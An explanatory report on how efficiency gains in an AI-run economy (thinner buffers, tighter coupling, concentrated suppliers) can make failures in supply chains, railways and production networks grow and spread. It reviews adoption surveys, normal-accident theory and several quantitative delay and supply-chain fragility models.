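# Systemic risk in highly efficient AI-run economies: how failures in software, power, logistics, finance and biology grow and spread

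## What systemic risk means in an economy run by AI

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a system of services disables the whole system. The term is most familiar from banking, where one bank's collapse can bring down others that lent to it, but it applies equally to power grids, ports, payment networks and the software they depend on. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) uses the term for harms that arise from AI's integration into infrastructure, cross from one sector to another and grow through feedback. The paper is about damage to the climate and ecosystems, but much of its description would also fit a failure of electricity or freight.

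An economy in which AI makes routine decisions may become more fragile as it becomes more efficient, because it keeps less in reserve, its parts are more closely connected, and they depend on the same few systems.

### How far today's economy is from one run by AI

In an AI-run economy, AI systems make most of the operating decisions in production, transport, energy and finance, such as how much stock to order, where to send each truck, which power station to run in the next hour and which loans to approve. People may still own the firms, set their goals and deal with exceptions. No country is close to this, and surveys of AI use give a rough idea of how far away it is.

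Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of American employers whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running copy of the series. Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, averaged over six surveys to early October. (His title refers to a change in the questionnaire. After an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" from the collection that began on October 19, so the newest figures may not be strictly comparable with the older ones.)

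An earlier change in the question's wording is better evidence about AI in operating decisions. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and in September 2025 about 12% of the largest firms said they used it. By February 2026, about 30% said yes to the broader question that replaced it. Some of that increase is real growth, but a good part of it probably comes from counting AI used in office work around production.

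AI use varies widely by sector. In early May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, against around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Counting firms understates how much of the economy AI touches, since most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, puts use at 18% of firms in the winter of 2025–26 but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In a poster that accompanies the paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that firms with AI use it most in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least in distribution, production and sourcing. Two thirds of these firms use AI only to help people with tasks, without replacing any. The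 survey's response rate was about 10%, so all of these figures deserve some caution.

AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves, come closer to running something. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Scaling agents in one function does not mean that they run the whole company, however. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all the survey's respondents had scaled agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing.

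Other surveys have found higher rates of AI adoption but little effect from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

These figures don't measure the share of operating decisions that AI makes. Firms that have used automated trading or grid control since long before the current wave of AI may also not think to mention it in a survey. Still, the figures show clearly enough that AI use is growing quickly, mostly in offices, and that firms use it least in the physical operations whose failure would do the most harm.

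### What "efficiency" can mean

Whether efficiency creates fragility depends on which kind a firm pursues. One kind comes from cutting slack (also called a buffer), which is the spare stock, time, capacity or capital that absorbs a disturbance but costs money while unused. Better forecasts make it look reasonable for a supermarket to cut its stock from three days to one, but the supermarket would then run out during a two-day strike at its supplier.

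Software can reprice a product or reroute a shipment in a fraction of a second. This speed saves money, but it also tightens the coupling between parts of the economy. Two parts are tightly coupled when a failure in one reaches the other before anyone can intervene.

Efficiency can also mean buying from fewer, larger suppliers, because a big supplier spreads its fixed costs over more customers. Schön and colleagues observe that a few frontier models and datasets dominate AI, for example, and argue that this concentration amplifies systemic risk. Firms that use similar models may also make similar mistakes.

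Failures can become more frequent, larger or longer, but not necessarily all at once. Having little slack tends to make failures more frequent, because disturbances that a buffer once absorbed now reach customers, and longer, because nothing maintains supply while engineers make repairs. Speed mainly makes failures larger, because a bad instruction can reach every site before a person has read the first alarm. Concentration may well make failures rarer, because a large supplier can afford better engineers and more testing, but each failure affects more customers at once. Outages also last longer if nobody still knows how to run the service by hand, and a firm that has automated the work has little reason to keep paying people who can.

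### Ten warehouses

An invented example shows the difference between the two main ways many things fail at once. A retailer has ten warehouses, each with its own control system, and each system is down on 1% of days, independently of the others. On an average day, 0.1 warehouses are down (10 × 0.01). At least one warehouse is down on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of days, or about 9.6%. The chance that all ten are down on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, which is effectively zero.

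Now suppose the retailer connects all ten warehouses to one shared controller, which is also down on 1% of days. The average loss is still 0.1 warehouses a day. Outages now occur on 1% of days instead of 9.6%, but each one stops all ten warehouses. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a component, supplier, model or shock, without one failure causing the next.

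A cascade, by contrast, is a failure that spreads from part to part because each depends on the one before. This can happen if the ten warehouses have separate controllers again but take over one another's work. Each handles 100 orders a day and has room for 110. When one stops, its orders pass to the other nine, which then get just over 111 each. If overloaded warehouses also stop, one fault shuts down all ten. With room for 112 orders each, the other nine would keep running, and all ten would stop only if two broke down on the same day.

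| Arrangement | Average warehouses lost per day | Days with any loss | Days with all ten lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controllers, no shared work | 0.10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| One shared controller | 0.10 | 1% | 1% |
| Separate controllers, shared work, room for 110 orders | 0.96 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Separate controllers, shared work, room for 112 orders | 0.13 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

The gap between 110 and 112 is a toy version of a critical threshold, the level of slack below which small disturbances grow into system-wide ones. The table also shows that extra room in each warehouse stops the cascade but does not protect against a failure of the shared controller, so the two mechanisms need different fixes. Protecting against a controller failure takes a second controller, preferably of a different design so that the same bug does not stop both.

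The example does not show whether sharing a controller is a good idea. A retailer that pools its budget might buy a shared controller that is down on only 0.1% of days. It would then lose a tenth as many warehouse-days as before, but it would still lose all ten warehouses at once about every thousand days. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse it is to lose ten warehouses together than one at a time. The difference may be slight for a shop selling garden furniture, but it is enormous for a region's only supply of insulin.

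### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that some systems will fail badly however well people run them. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. Perrow called a system complex when its parts interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see, and tightly coupled when its processes follow a fixed sequence and timetable with little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely hurts another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its operators can at least understand what is going wrong. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, Perrow argued, small faults will sooner or later combine faster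 than anyone can work out what is happening. He called the result a normal accident because, given the system's design, such accidents are to be expected, even if they are rare.

Adding backups may help less than expected, because each backup is one more part that can interact with the others. Staff who trust the backup may watch less carefully, and managers may use the added safety as a reason to run the plant faster. Reorganising the system also involves a trade-off. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises the theory that decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising it does the reverse. The retailer with one controller made its operation easier to understand, but its warehouses now fail together.

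Several authors have applied the argument to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas (2018), who argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, interact at high speed, and come from developers who balance safety against other aims while racing one another. The speed and opacity correspond closely to Perrow's two conditions. The race between developers concerns incentives, and would make matters worse under almost any theory of accidents.

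Perrow did not think every disaster was a normal accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that in the 1999 edition of his book, he attributed the Bhopal chemical leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl explosion to serious failures of management. This exception leaves the theory hard to test, because almost any accident involves some bad management, so a critic can nearly always say that better managers would have prevented it. Calling an accident inevitable also doesn't specify how often it will happen, and one that is certain to happen once in ten thousand years is little cause for concern.

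The main reply came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They studied American nuclear aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, all of which ought to have had terrible accidents but mostly had not. Roberts suggested calling an organisation high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Later researchers suggested that these organisations all treat small anomalies as symptoms of something larger, distrust simple explanations, and in an emergency let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever that person's rank. On this view, people can prevent serious accidents by organising well.

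Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies this to AI. He argues that every AI system has a human organisation around it, and that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. This is a demanding standard. The Berkeley cases relied on constant training, overlapping checks and staff with the time to notice something odd. An aircraft carrier does not have to compete on price, but a cost-cutting firm would count all of these as slack.

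Safety engineers have criticized both schools. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object to narrow definitions, ambiguous concepts and the confusion of reliability with safety. The difference between reliability and safety is important for software, because a routing program can meet its specification every time and still send trucks towards a flooded bridge if nobody considered floods when writing the specification. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that high-reliability research has limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

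### The claim and the case against it

This report examines the claim that, as AI takes over more operating decisions, competition rewards firms that hold less slack, act faster and buy from the cheapest large supplier. On this account, each choice makes sense for the firm, which keeps the savings but bears only part of the losses when a whole sector stops. Ordinary performance improves, so the change looks like progress, but more of the remaining risk comes from rare events that hit many firms at once, spread before people can act and last longer because the stocks and skills that once helped with recovery have gone.

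The opposing view is that the information and speed AI provides are a kind of buffer, and cost less than warehouses full of spare parts. People already run fragile systems, often badly, and much of the slack in an economy exists because managers cannot see what is coming. A firm that forecasts demand well and can find another route within seconds may be safer with one day of stock than its predecessor was with three. AI can also spot a failing transformer or a network intruder before a human would, and when engineers find a flaw in shared software, they can fix it everywhere in an afternoon.

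Both sides could be right about different failures. The shared controller in the example cut the number of bad days by nearly nine tenths, but every remaining bad day was a total failure. The rarity of these failures also makes the dispute hard to settle from experience alone, because a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of total failure each day has about a 37% chance of getting through its first thousand days without one.

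## How competition removes slack until small shocks spread

The warehouses in the earlier example kept one another running when each had room for 112 orders, but all stopped when each had room for only 110. A whole economy may have a similar threshold, and competition may push firms towards it. Physicists and economists have studied both ideas using simple mathematical models of railways and supply chains. The models below leave out AI, but they help in working out what better forecasts and faster reordering would change.

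### How delays build up

A train can leave only when its carriages, driver and conductor have all arrived, so one late arrival can delay a train that is otherwise ready. Timetables include spare minutes to absorb such delays. *Timeliness criticality in complex systems* (Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues, 2023) models what happens across a large network when operators cut that spare time.

Each task in the model waits for K others. Its delay depends on the latest of those K inputs, on a time buffer B, and on a new random delay of its own:

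delay = max(0, worst input delay − B) + new delay

The first term never falls below zero, because a task cannot start before its scheduled time. Suppose a train waits for two others, which are 2 and 5 minutes late. The timetable has 3 spare minutes, and a stuck door adds another minute of delay. The train leaves 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 minutes late. With 6 spare minutes, it would leave 1 minute late, entirely because of the door.

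Over thousands of tasks and many rounds, this rule leads to one of two outcomes. If the buffer is large, delays stay small. If it is too small, each round runs later than the last, without limit. Moran and colleagues calculated the critical buffer that separates the two outcomes, for a very large network in which every task gets K new inputs at random each round. They assumed that new delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones become steadily rarer. With the average new delay as the unit of time, the critical buffer is the larger solution of

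B·e^(−B) = 1/(eK)

The equation comes from following one very long delay through a single round. Suppose the network has settled down, and the chance of a delay longer than τ falls off as e^(−ατ) when τ is large. The worst of K inputs is about K times as likely as any one of them to be that late. The buffer multiplies the chance by e^(−αB), and the new random delay multiplies it by 1/(1 − α). If the pattern is to stay the same from round to round, these factors must multiply to one:

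K·e^(−αB)/(1 − α) = 1

The minimum of the left side over all α is K·B·e^(1−B). With a large buffer, this minimum is below one, so some α satisfies the equation and delays settle down. At the critical buffer, the minimum equals one. With any smaller buffer, no α satisfies the equation, so delays keep growing.

When each task has one input, the buffer only has to match the average new delay. With two inputs it has to be 2.7 times the average, with five inputs 4.0 times, with ten 4.9 times and with a hundred 7.6 times. If the buffer is smaller than this, the average delay grows every round by the shortfall. For example, if each train on a railway waits for five others and picks up one minute of new delay on average, a three-minute buffer lets the average delay grow by about a minute every round. The required buffer rises only slowly as inputs are added, so a more complicated network does not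 need enormously more slack.

When Moran and colleagues simulated 10,000 tasks with five inputs each, the threshold was about 3.67 instead of 3.99, which they attributed to the network's limited size. Above the threshold, the simulated network recovered from every disturbance, but recovery took longer as the buffer got closer to the threshold. They measured "avalanches", periods in which the average delay exceeds the buffer. By their estimates, halving the margin above the threshold makes the average avalanche about 1.8 times as long and 3.2 times as large.

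Firms rarely publish detailed records of deliveries to one another, so Moran and colleagues tested the model on records of when high school pupils met each other and when employees at a workplace did. They treated each meeting as a task through which lateness could spread. Both networks had a threshold, although delays grew much more gradually just below it than in the simple model. The threshold evidently does not depend on the model's simplified pattern of connections, but meetings between people are a poor guide to how close a real supply chain is to its threshold.

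Belkoura and Zanin (2016), in *Phase changes in delay propagation networks*, studied flights across Europe in 2011 and found that ordinary and abnormal delays spread through the network in different patterns. They also estimated the size of delay at which the pattern changes. The study supports Moran and colleagues' model only loosely, because its threshold is a size of delay, while theirs is an amount of slack.

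### When stock runs short

A factory with spare parts can keep working when a delivery is late, so stock works much like spare minutes in a timetable. Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) built a model of an economy around this comparison in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*.

Each firm in the model makes one product from K inputs and cannot replace one input with another, so a carmaker missing only a chip makes no cars. In each round, every firm's productivity goes up or down at random, independently of other firms', and σ measures the typical size of these shocks. Firms order inputs with the aim of holding enough for the next round plus a reserve for κ more rounds, so κ = 0 means just-in-time production. Part of the stock spoils each round. A supplier that cannot fill all its orders divides what it has among its customers in proportion to their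 orders.

Suppose one supplier delivers less than its customers ordered in one round. Customers with enough stock keep producing as planned, and the shortage ends there. The others produce less, so their own customers go short too. Firms also lower their production targets when inputs are scarce, so a brief shortage can turn into a lasting fall in output.

Martin and colleagues found that output varies around a steady level when an economy has enough stock for the size of its shocks. With too little stock, a large economy eventually collapses completely, even though every shock starts at a single firm. When each firm had six suppliers and κ was 2.6, the boundary between these outcomes was at a shock size of σ ≈ 0.78. Once σ was above about 1, no amount of stock prevented collapse.

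At a σ of 0.78, an ordinary bad round, one standard deviation below normal, cuts a firm's productivity by more than half. Few real firms have swings that large from one week to the next, so this version of the economy is hard to destabilize. It is much easier to destabilize when goods spoil quickly. Firms that hold enough stock for two rounds are then safe only up to σ ≈ 0.27, where an ordinary bad round cuts productivity by about a quarter.

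Output becomes less steady well before the boundary. To measure this, Martin and colleagues divided the volatility of total output by that of the underlying productivity shocks. This ratio is about one when shocks are small and stocks are large. It rises without limit near the boundary, roughly doubling each time the remaining distance falls to a quarter. For goods that spoil quickly, it roughly quadruples each time the distance halves.

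Rising volatility could therefore serve as a warning, although in some models multi-stage supply chains collapse more abruptly. An economy that is already over the boundary can also look healthy for a long time. In the version with fast-spoiling goods, the time to collapse is about σ_c/(σ − σ_c) rounds, where σ is the shock size and σ_c is the largest shock size the economy can withstand. Shocks 1% above that limit would cause collapse in about 100 rounds, and shocks 50% above it in about two.

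The model's most obvious weakness is that it has no prices. In a real shortage, prices rise, some buyers give up, and others find substitutes. Martin and colleagues reply that prices cannot produce missing parts overnight. They cite a calculation that prices in a standard model of the 2022 European gas crisis had to rise 35-fold to balance supply and demand, whereas in practice much of the adjustment came through rationing and lower demand. This defence is fair for the first days or weeks of a shortage, but weaker for a collapse that takes many months. No modern economy has seen every firm's output fall to zero, as happens in the model, so the boundary is best read as the point where shortages begin to cause further shortages.

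### Why firms cut stock that the economy needs

The model doesn't include the cost of storage either. Martin and colleagues argue separately that competition drives firms to hold less stock, because a firm bears only part of the losses from a shortage. Suppose a manufacturer cuts its stock of a part from two weeks to one and saves €1 million a year in storage and finance. Its expected losses from stoppages rise by €600,000 a year, and those of its customers and their customers rise by a combined €900,000. The manufacturer gains €400,000 a year, but the economy as a whole loses €500,000.

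A contract with penalties for late delivery can make the manufacturer bear some of its customers' losses. But such contracts usually cover only the direct customer, and a firm four steps down the chain may not know the manufacturer exists. A rival that keeps two weeks of stock has higher costs, and it can still run out of other parts if its suppliers have cut their stock.

Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, add that long periods without trouble encourage managers to cut further. A railway that has run smoothly for years may start to see its replacement crews as a waste of money. Manufacturers may drop a second supplier, or sign an exclusive supply contract to get a better price. In the paper's example of a system with too little room to recover, winter weather caused scattered delays on the Dutch railways early on the morning of February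 3, 2012. The delays worsened through the day until controllers lost track of the situation, and a significant part of the network shut down.

Holding stock is not always a competitive disadvantage, because it can be very valuable to a firm in a crisis. Martin and colleagues cite a study by Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues (2022) of French firms during the supply disruption early in the Covid-19 pandemic. By their account, firms that entered the crisis with low inventories lost substantially more output than firms with higher ones, and firms with few alternative suppliers also lost more. The benefit of extra suppliers probably depends on where they are, since a lockdown can close many of them at once.

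The French result gives firms a selfish reason to hold some stock, and a manager who remembers 2020 may well act on it. But the study compared firms with one another, so it measured the effect of stock on the firms that held it, not on everyone further down the chain. Firms that count only their own benefit will still hold less than the economy needs.

### Does the economy drift towards the threshold?

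The physicist Per Bak proposed that some systems move towards their threshold by themselves, an idea called self-organized criticality. The usual illustration is a pile of sand that grows as grains fall on it.

*The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) explains the sandpile in terms of R, the average number of other grains that one rolling grain sets moving. When R is below 1, the average avalanche contains 1/(1 − R) grains, which is 2 grains when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At R = 1, avalanches have no typical size. Most are still small, but a single grain can occasionally bring down much of the pile.

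In most systems, R would be close to one only by coincidence. In the sandpile, though, added sand steepens the slope and raises R, while avalanches flatten the slope and lower R. The pile therefore keeps returning to the slope at which large avalanches become possible.

Bak, Kan Chen, José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford applied this to the economy in 1993. Each firm in their model bought from exactly two suppliers and could produce either two units or nothing, and small changes in demand set off waves of orders of every size. Bouchaud likes the idea but finds the model somewhat artificial. Bak and his colleagues chose production rules that put the model at the critical point from the start, so it does not explain how a real supply chain would reach that point.

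Shrinking buffers are a more plausible explanation. When a timetable has plenty of slack, cutting a minute causes only small, occasional disruptions, so operators feel justified in cutting another. They keep cutting until a major breakdown, after which regulators usually demand more slack and the cycle begins again. Bouchaud compares this to the economist Hyman Minsky's account of banking, in which governments impose safeguards after a crash and bankers persuade them to remove the safeguards once the memory of the crash fades. Rules that require minimum buffers are meant to interrupt the cycle before the breakdown.

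The idea might also explain why economic growth varies so much, an old puzzle in economics. In *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), Bouchaud notes that annual growth in the United States has averaged about 3% since 1950, with typical swings of 2.5 percentage points, and that economists have struggled to find shocks large enough to explain those swings. If the economy is near a threshold, small shocks would be enough to cause them.

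Another explanation comes from the economist Xavier Gabaix, who has argued that a few firms are so large that their own good and bad years are visible in national output. An economy could also swing up and down because firms overreact to one another, even if it isn't near a threshold. Bouchaud points out that the data might distinguish some of these cases. Near a threshold, extreme swings should be fairly common and disturbances should have long-lasting effects, whereas an economy that fluctuates through overreaction need not show either.

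Not every network with delays behaves like a sandpile. *Phase Synchronization in Railway Timetables* (2010) includes a model in which late trains hold up connecting passengers and can make other trains wait. In that model, large pile-ups of delay become exponentially rarer with size, so very large ones are far less common than in a system at its critical point.

Bouchaud calls the models he reviews, including the two about buffers, "toy models", and says there is "no smoking gun" to show that real economies work this way. He still thinks that economists who believe in a stable equilibrium have the harder case to make. Even if he is right, that would not show that competition has brought any particular supply chain close to its threshold. The theoretical case for a threshold is fairly strong, since it appears in two different models and under several different assumptions, but the claim that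 firms drift towards it rests mainly on a sensible account of their incentives.

### Buffers tuned to expected shocks

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed a different route to fragility, which they called highly optimized tolerance. In their account, fragility comes from careful design rather than drift. Designers make a system withstand the shocks that experience has led them to expect, and the same design leaves it exposed to other shocks.

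Carlson and Doyle's best-known example is a forest where sparks are more likely to land in some places than in others. To get the most timber, a forester puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common and plants large unbroken stands where they are rare. This forest yields more timber than one with evenly spaced firebreaks, and ordinary fires stay small. But if sparks start landing where they used to be rare, a single fire can burn an enormous area.

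A firm's stock can have the same weakness. Suppose a factory needs two parts, each from a different supplier, and can afford to keep ten days of stock in total. One supplier has stopped ten times as often as the other, so the factory keeps nine days of its part and one day of the other. This is a good choice as long as past stoppages predict future ones. But if a flood closes the reliable supplier for a week, the factory stops on the second day, whereas with five days of each part it would have kept going until the sixth.

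Vardi (2021) similarly argues in *Engineers and economists prize efficiency but nature favors resilience* that efficiency requires the best possible fit to the existing environment, while resilience is the ability to adapt when the environment changes suddenly. AI is likely to improve the fit because it can find patterns in past failures that a human planner would miss, and this should reduce ordinary stoppages. A better fit does not protect against kinds of failure that are absent from the data, and it may make things worse if the firm achieves it by moving stock away from places where trouble has been rare.

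### What better forecasting would change

AI could make the economy in Martin and colleagues' model safer by helping firms prevent shocks or prepare for them. If it predicts that a machine is about to fail, engineers can repair the machine first, which lowers σ. Forecasting a supplier's trouble does not prevent it, but customers can order early, so only the unexpected part of the shock does harm. If firms keep the same amount of stock, smaller surprises leave the economy further from the boundary.

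The outcome is less clear if firms also cut their stock. For goods that spoil quickly, Martin and colleagues derived a simple formula for the largest shock that an economy can withstand:

σ_c = ln(stock)/(2√(ln K))

Here stock is what a firm has on hand, measured in rounds of normal use, and K is again the number of inputs. The table applies the formula to an invented case in which every firm has six inputs. Better forecasting halves σ from 0.20 to 0.10, and firms respond by halving their spare stock from one extra round to half a round.

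| Situation | Shock size σ | Stock, in rounds of normal use | Largest σ the economy can withstand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before better forecasting | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.26 | Resilient |
| Better forecasts, same stock | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.26 | Resilient, with a wide margin |
| Better forecasts, less stock | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | Resilient |
| Forecasts stop working, less stock | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.15 | Fragile |

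While the forecasts work, the economy with less stock is about as safe as before, and it saves money every day. If the forecasts stop working, perhaps because of a software outage or because conditions no longer resemble the model's training data, shocks return to their old size. Only the old, larger stock could have absorbed them. Output would collapse after about three rounds, according to the formula for the time to collapse. If automation has also shortened each round from a week to a day, people would have three days to respond instead of three weeks.

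Firms might cut stock without anyone deciding to take more risk. A common textbook rule sets a firm's safety stock by multiplying its typical forecast error by a number that reflects how often it is willing to run out. Suppose the typical error is 100 units and the firm accepts running out in about one order cycle in forty. The multiplier is then about 2, so the firm keeps 200 spare units. If AI halves the typical error, the same rule gives 100 spare units, and the chance of an ordinary shortage stays the same. But if a port closure cuts deliveries by 150 units, which the old stock would have covered, the firm now runs out.

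A firm could instead keep its 200 units and have far fewer shortages. Some firms surely would, especially where running out has serious consequences, as in a hospital pharmacy. Others would probably split the gain between smaller stocks and fewer shortages. In the model, this split matters more than the size of the improvement.

History suggests that firms use at least part of the gain from better forecasting to hold less stock. Martin and colleagues describe a shift over several decades towards just-in-time supply. Over the same period, computers made firms much better at forecasting demand and tracking deliveries. This is weak evidence that these improvements caused the shift, because storage costs and cheaper transport also encouraged firms to hold less stock. It would be more informative to follow firms before and after they adopt AI forecasting, recording their stocks and their losses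 in the next disruption. Useful results may take some time, because firms that use AI still use it least in distribution, production and sourcing. Experiments with AI ordering agents are quicker but more artificial.

### Switching suppliers quickly

The best news for AI in Martin and colleagues' paper is that the fragile kind of economy disappeared from their model when firms had enough possible suppliers for each input. To model this multisourcing, they let each firm choose among M suppliers for each input and always buy from whichever was producing most.

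A firm needs only a few suppliers of each input. In any round, each supplier has roughly an even chance of doing worse than usual, so the chance that all M suppliers of an input do so is 1/2^M. A firm with K inputs can expect this to happen to K/2^M of them. That number is below one when M is greater than ln K/ln 2, the condition Martin and colleagues derived. For a firm with ten inputs, the limit is about 3.3, so it needs four suppliers of each input: its usual one and three alternatives.

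Adding suppliers helps even when M stays well below the limit, because the largest shock the economy can withstand then grows with the square root of M. In the last row of the table, a second supplier for every input would raise this maximum from 0.15 to about 0.21. That would be just enough to make the economy resilient again, although the formula is only a rough guide with so few inputs.

This result depends on firms switching suppliers quickly. A new supplier helps only if its parts arrive before the shortage has spread, and Martin and colleagues assume that firms can switch in every round. AI could shorten the search for a supplier from weeks to minutes, and could check prices and delivery times across thousands of firms. It can do less about physical limits, because an aircraft manufacturer has to test a new supplier's parts before using them, and a chip factory already at full capacity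 has no extra chips to sell. AI would probably help most with standard goods that many firms already make, and least with specialised parts, whose absence is more likely to stop production.

The calculation also assumes that suppliers fail independently. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and that a large shock to the whole economy could still cause a crisis. Four suppliers offer little more protection than one if they are all in the same flooded valley, depend on the same cloud provider, or buy a crucial component from the same factory.

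Switching suppliers can also spread disruption. Bouchaud's 2026 review describes a model by Célian Colon and Bouchaud in which firms keep changing suppliers to reduce their costs. If firms can see the whole network and switch as often as they like, they arrive at the one best arrangement. If they can see only part of the network, or can change only a few suppliers at a time, they can end up in any of an enormous number of arrangements, depending on accidents such as who switched first. A single firm's failure can then start a wave of switching that reshapes the entire network.

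This matters for AI purchasing because speed helps an individual firm more reliably than it helps all firms together. When a supplier fails, one customer can solve its problem by moving its orders within a second, but if a thousand customers do the same and their software picks the same replacement, the orders may overwhelm that supplier before it can hire more workers. Fast switching removes the fragile regime only when the alternative suppliers have spare capacity, which competition gives them a reason to cut.

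## Why complex supply chains can fail abruptly

In Martin and colleagues' model, the fragile regime disappeared when firms had several suppliers for each input, because they could always switch to whichever supplier was producing most. Firms cannot do this for many inputs. For example, Rolls-Royce designed the Trent 900 engine for the Airbus A380, and Airbus could not have bought a substitute off the shelf. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) modelled an economy that depends on such made-to-order inputs and found that a very small fall in the reliability of its supply links can stop almost all production.

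### From one firm to a whole chain

Each product in the model needs m different inputs, and each firm has n possible suppliers of each input. Every supply link works with probability x, independently of the others. A link might fail because a shipment goes missing, someone misreads a specification or a bank refuses a loan. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can also produce. The chain begins with firms that need no made-to-order inputs and can always produce.

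If a share r of suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is

R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

A supplier delivers only if it can produce, which has probability r, and its link to the firm works, which has probability x. It therefore delivers with probability xr. All n suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − xr)^n, so the firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)^n. The firm needs all m inputs, so it can produce with probability [1 − (1 − xr)^n]^m.

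Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers of each, and each supply link works 85% of the time. At the first stage every supplier can produce, so r, the share able to produce, is 1. Both suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability 0.15², or 2.25%, so the firm gets each input 97.75% of the time and both inputs 95.6% of the time. At the second stage only 95.6% of suppliers can produce, and the same calculation gives 93.1%. Repeating it gives the share of firms able to produce after any number of stages.

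| Link reliability x | 1 stage | 5 stages | 20 stages | 50 stages | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 96% | 90% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 95% | 87% | 79% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 83% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a very deep chain, firms and their suppliers are in the same position, so production settles at a level where R(r) = r. If u = xr is the chance that a given supplier delivers, this condition becomes, for two inputs and two suppliers,

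x · u(2 − u)² = 1

For any probability u, the largest possible value of u(2 − u)² is 32/27, at u = 2/3, so no level of production above zero can sustain itself if x is below 27/32, or about 0.844. The share of firms able to produce is 64/81, or 79%, when x is exactly 27/32, and it drops straight to zero when x falls any lower.

Low but steady production is impossible because a firm needs both inputs at once. If only 10% of suppliers could produce and links worked 85% of the time, a firm would get any one input about 16% of the time but both less than 3% of the time. Firms at the next stage would do even worse. When each product needs only one made-to-order input, production falls gradually as links become less reliable. With two suppliers, 56% of firms in a very deep chain can produce when links work 60% of the time, about 8% when they work 51% of the time, and none when they work 50% of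 the time.

### How deep and complex real chains are

The theorem describes what happens as chains become deeper without limit, but real chains are much shorter. At five stages, lowering x from 0.85 to 0.84 only cuts output from about 90% to 87%. The collapse in the table takes about fifty stages. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota tried to map its suppliers. It reached the tenth level and listed 400,000 items, but didn't finish. Some of those levels probably don't count towards depth in the model, which includes only stages that rely on made-to-order inputs.

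The fall is steep in much shorter chains when each product needs more inputs. In an online appendix, Elliott, Golub and Leduc calculated what happens in a six-stage chain where each product needs five inputs and each input has four possible suppliers. Lowering x, the chance that a link works, from 0.66 to 0.61 cut the share of firms able to produce from 80% to 10%. This calculation gives better evidence than the theorem does that a real chain could have this problem. But its links are very unreliable, failing more than a third of the time. If they worked 90% of the time, more than 99% of firms in the same chain could produce.

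In the model, the danger comes from a small decline in every link at once, such as when credit tightens or ports become congested. One firm's failure makes no difference to total output because there are so many firms. The theorem therefore does not describe some well-known disruptions in which a single failure spread widely. A fire at a Philips chip plant in March 2000 stopped production at Ericsson, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business. In 1998, two strikes at General Motors parts plants led 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants to shut down.

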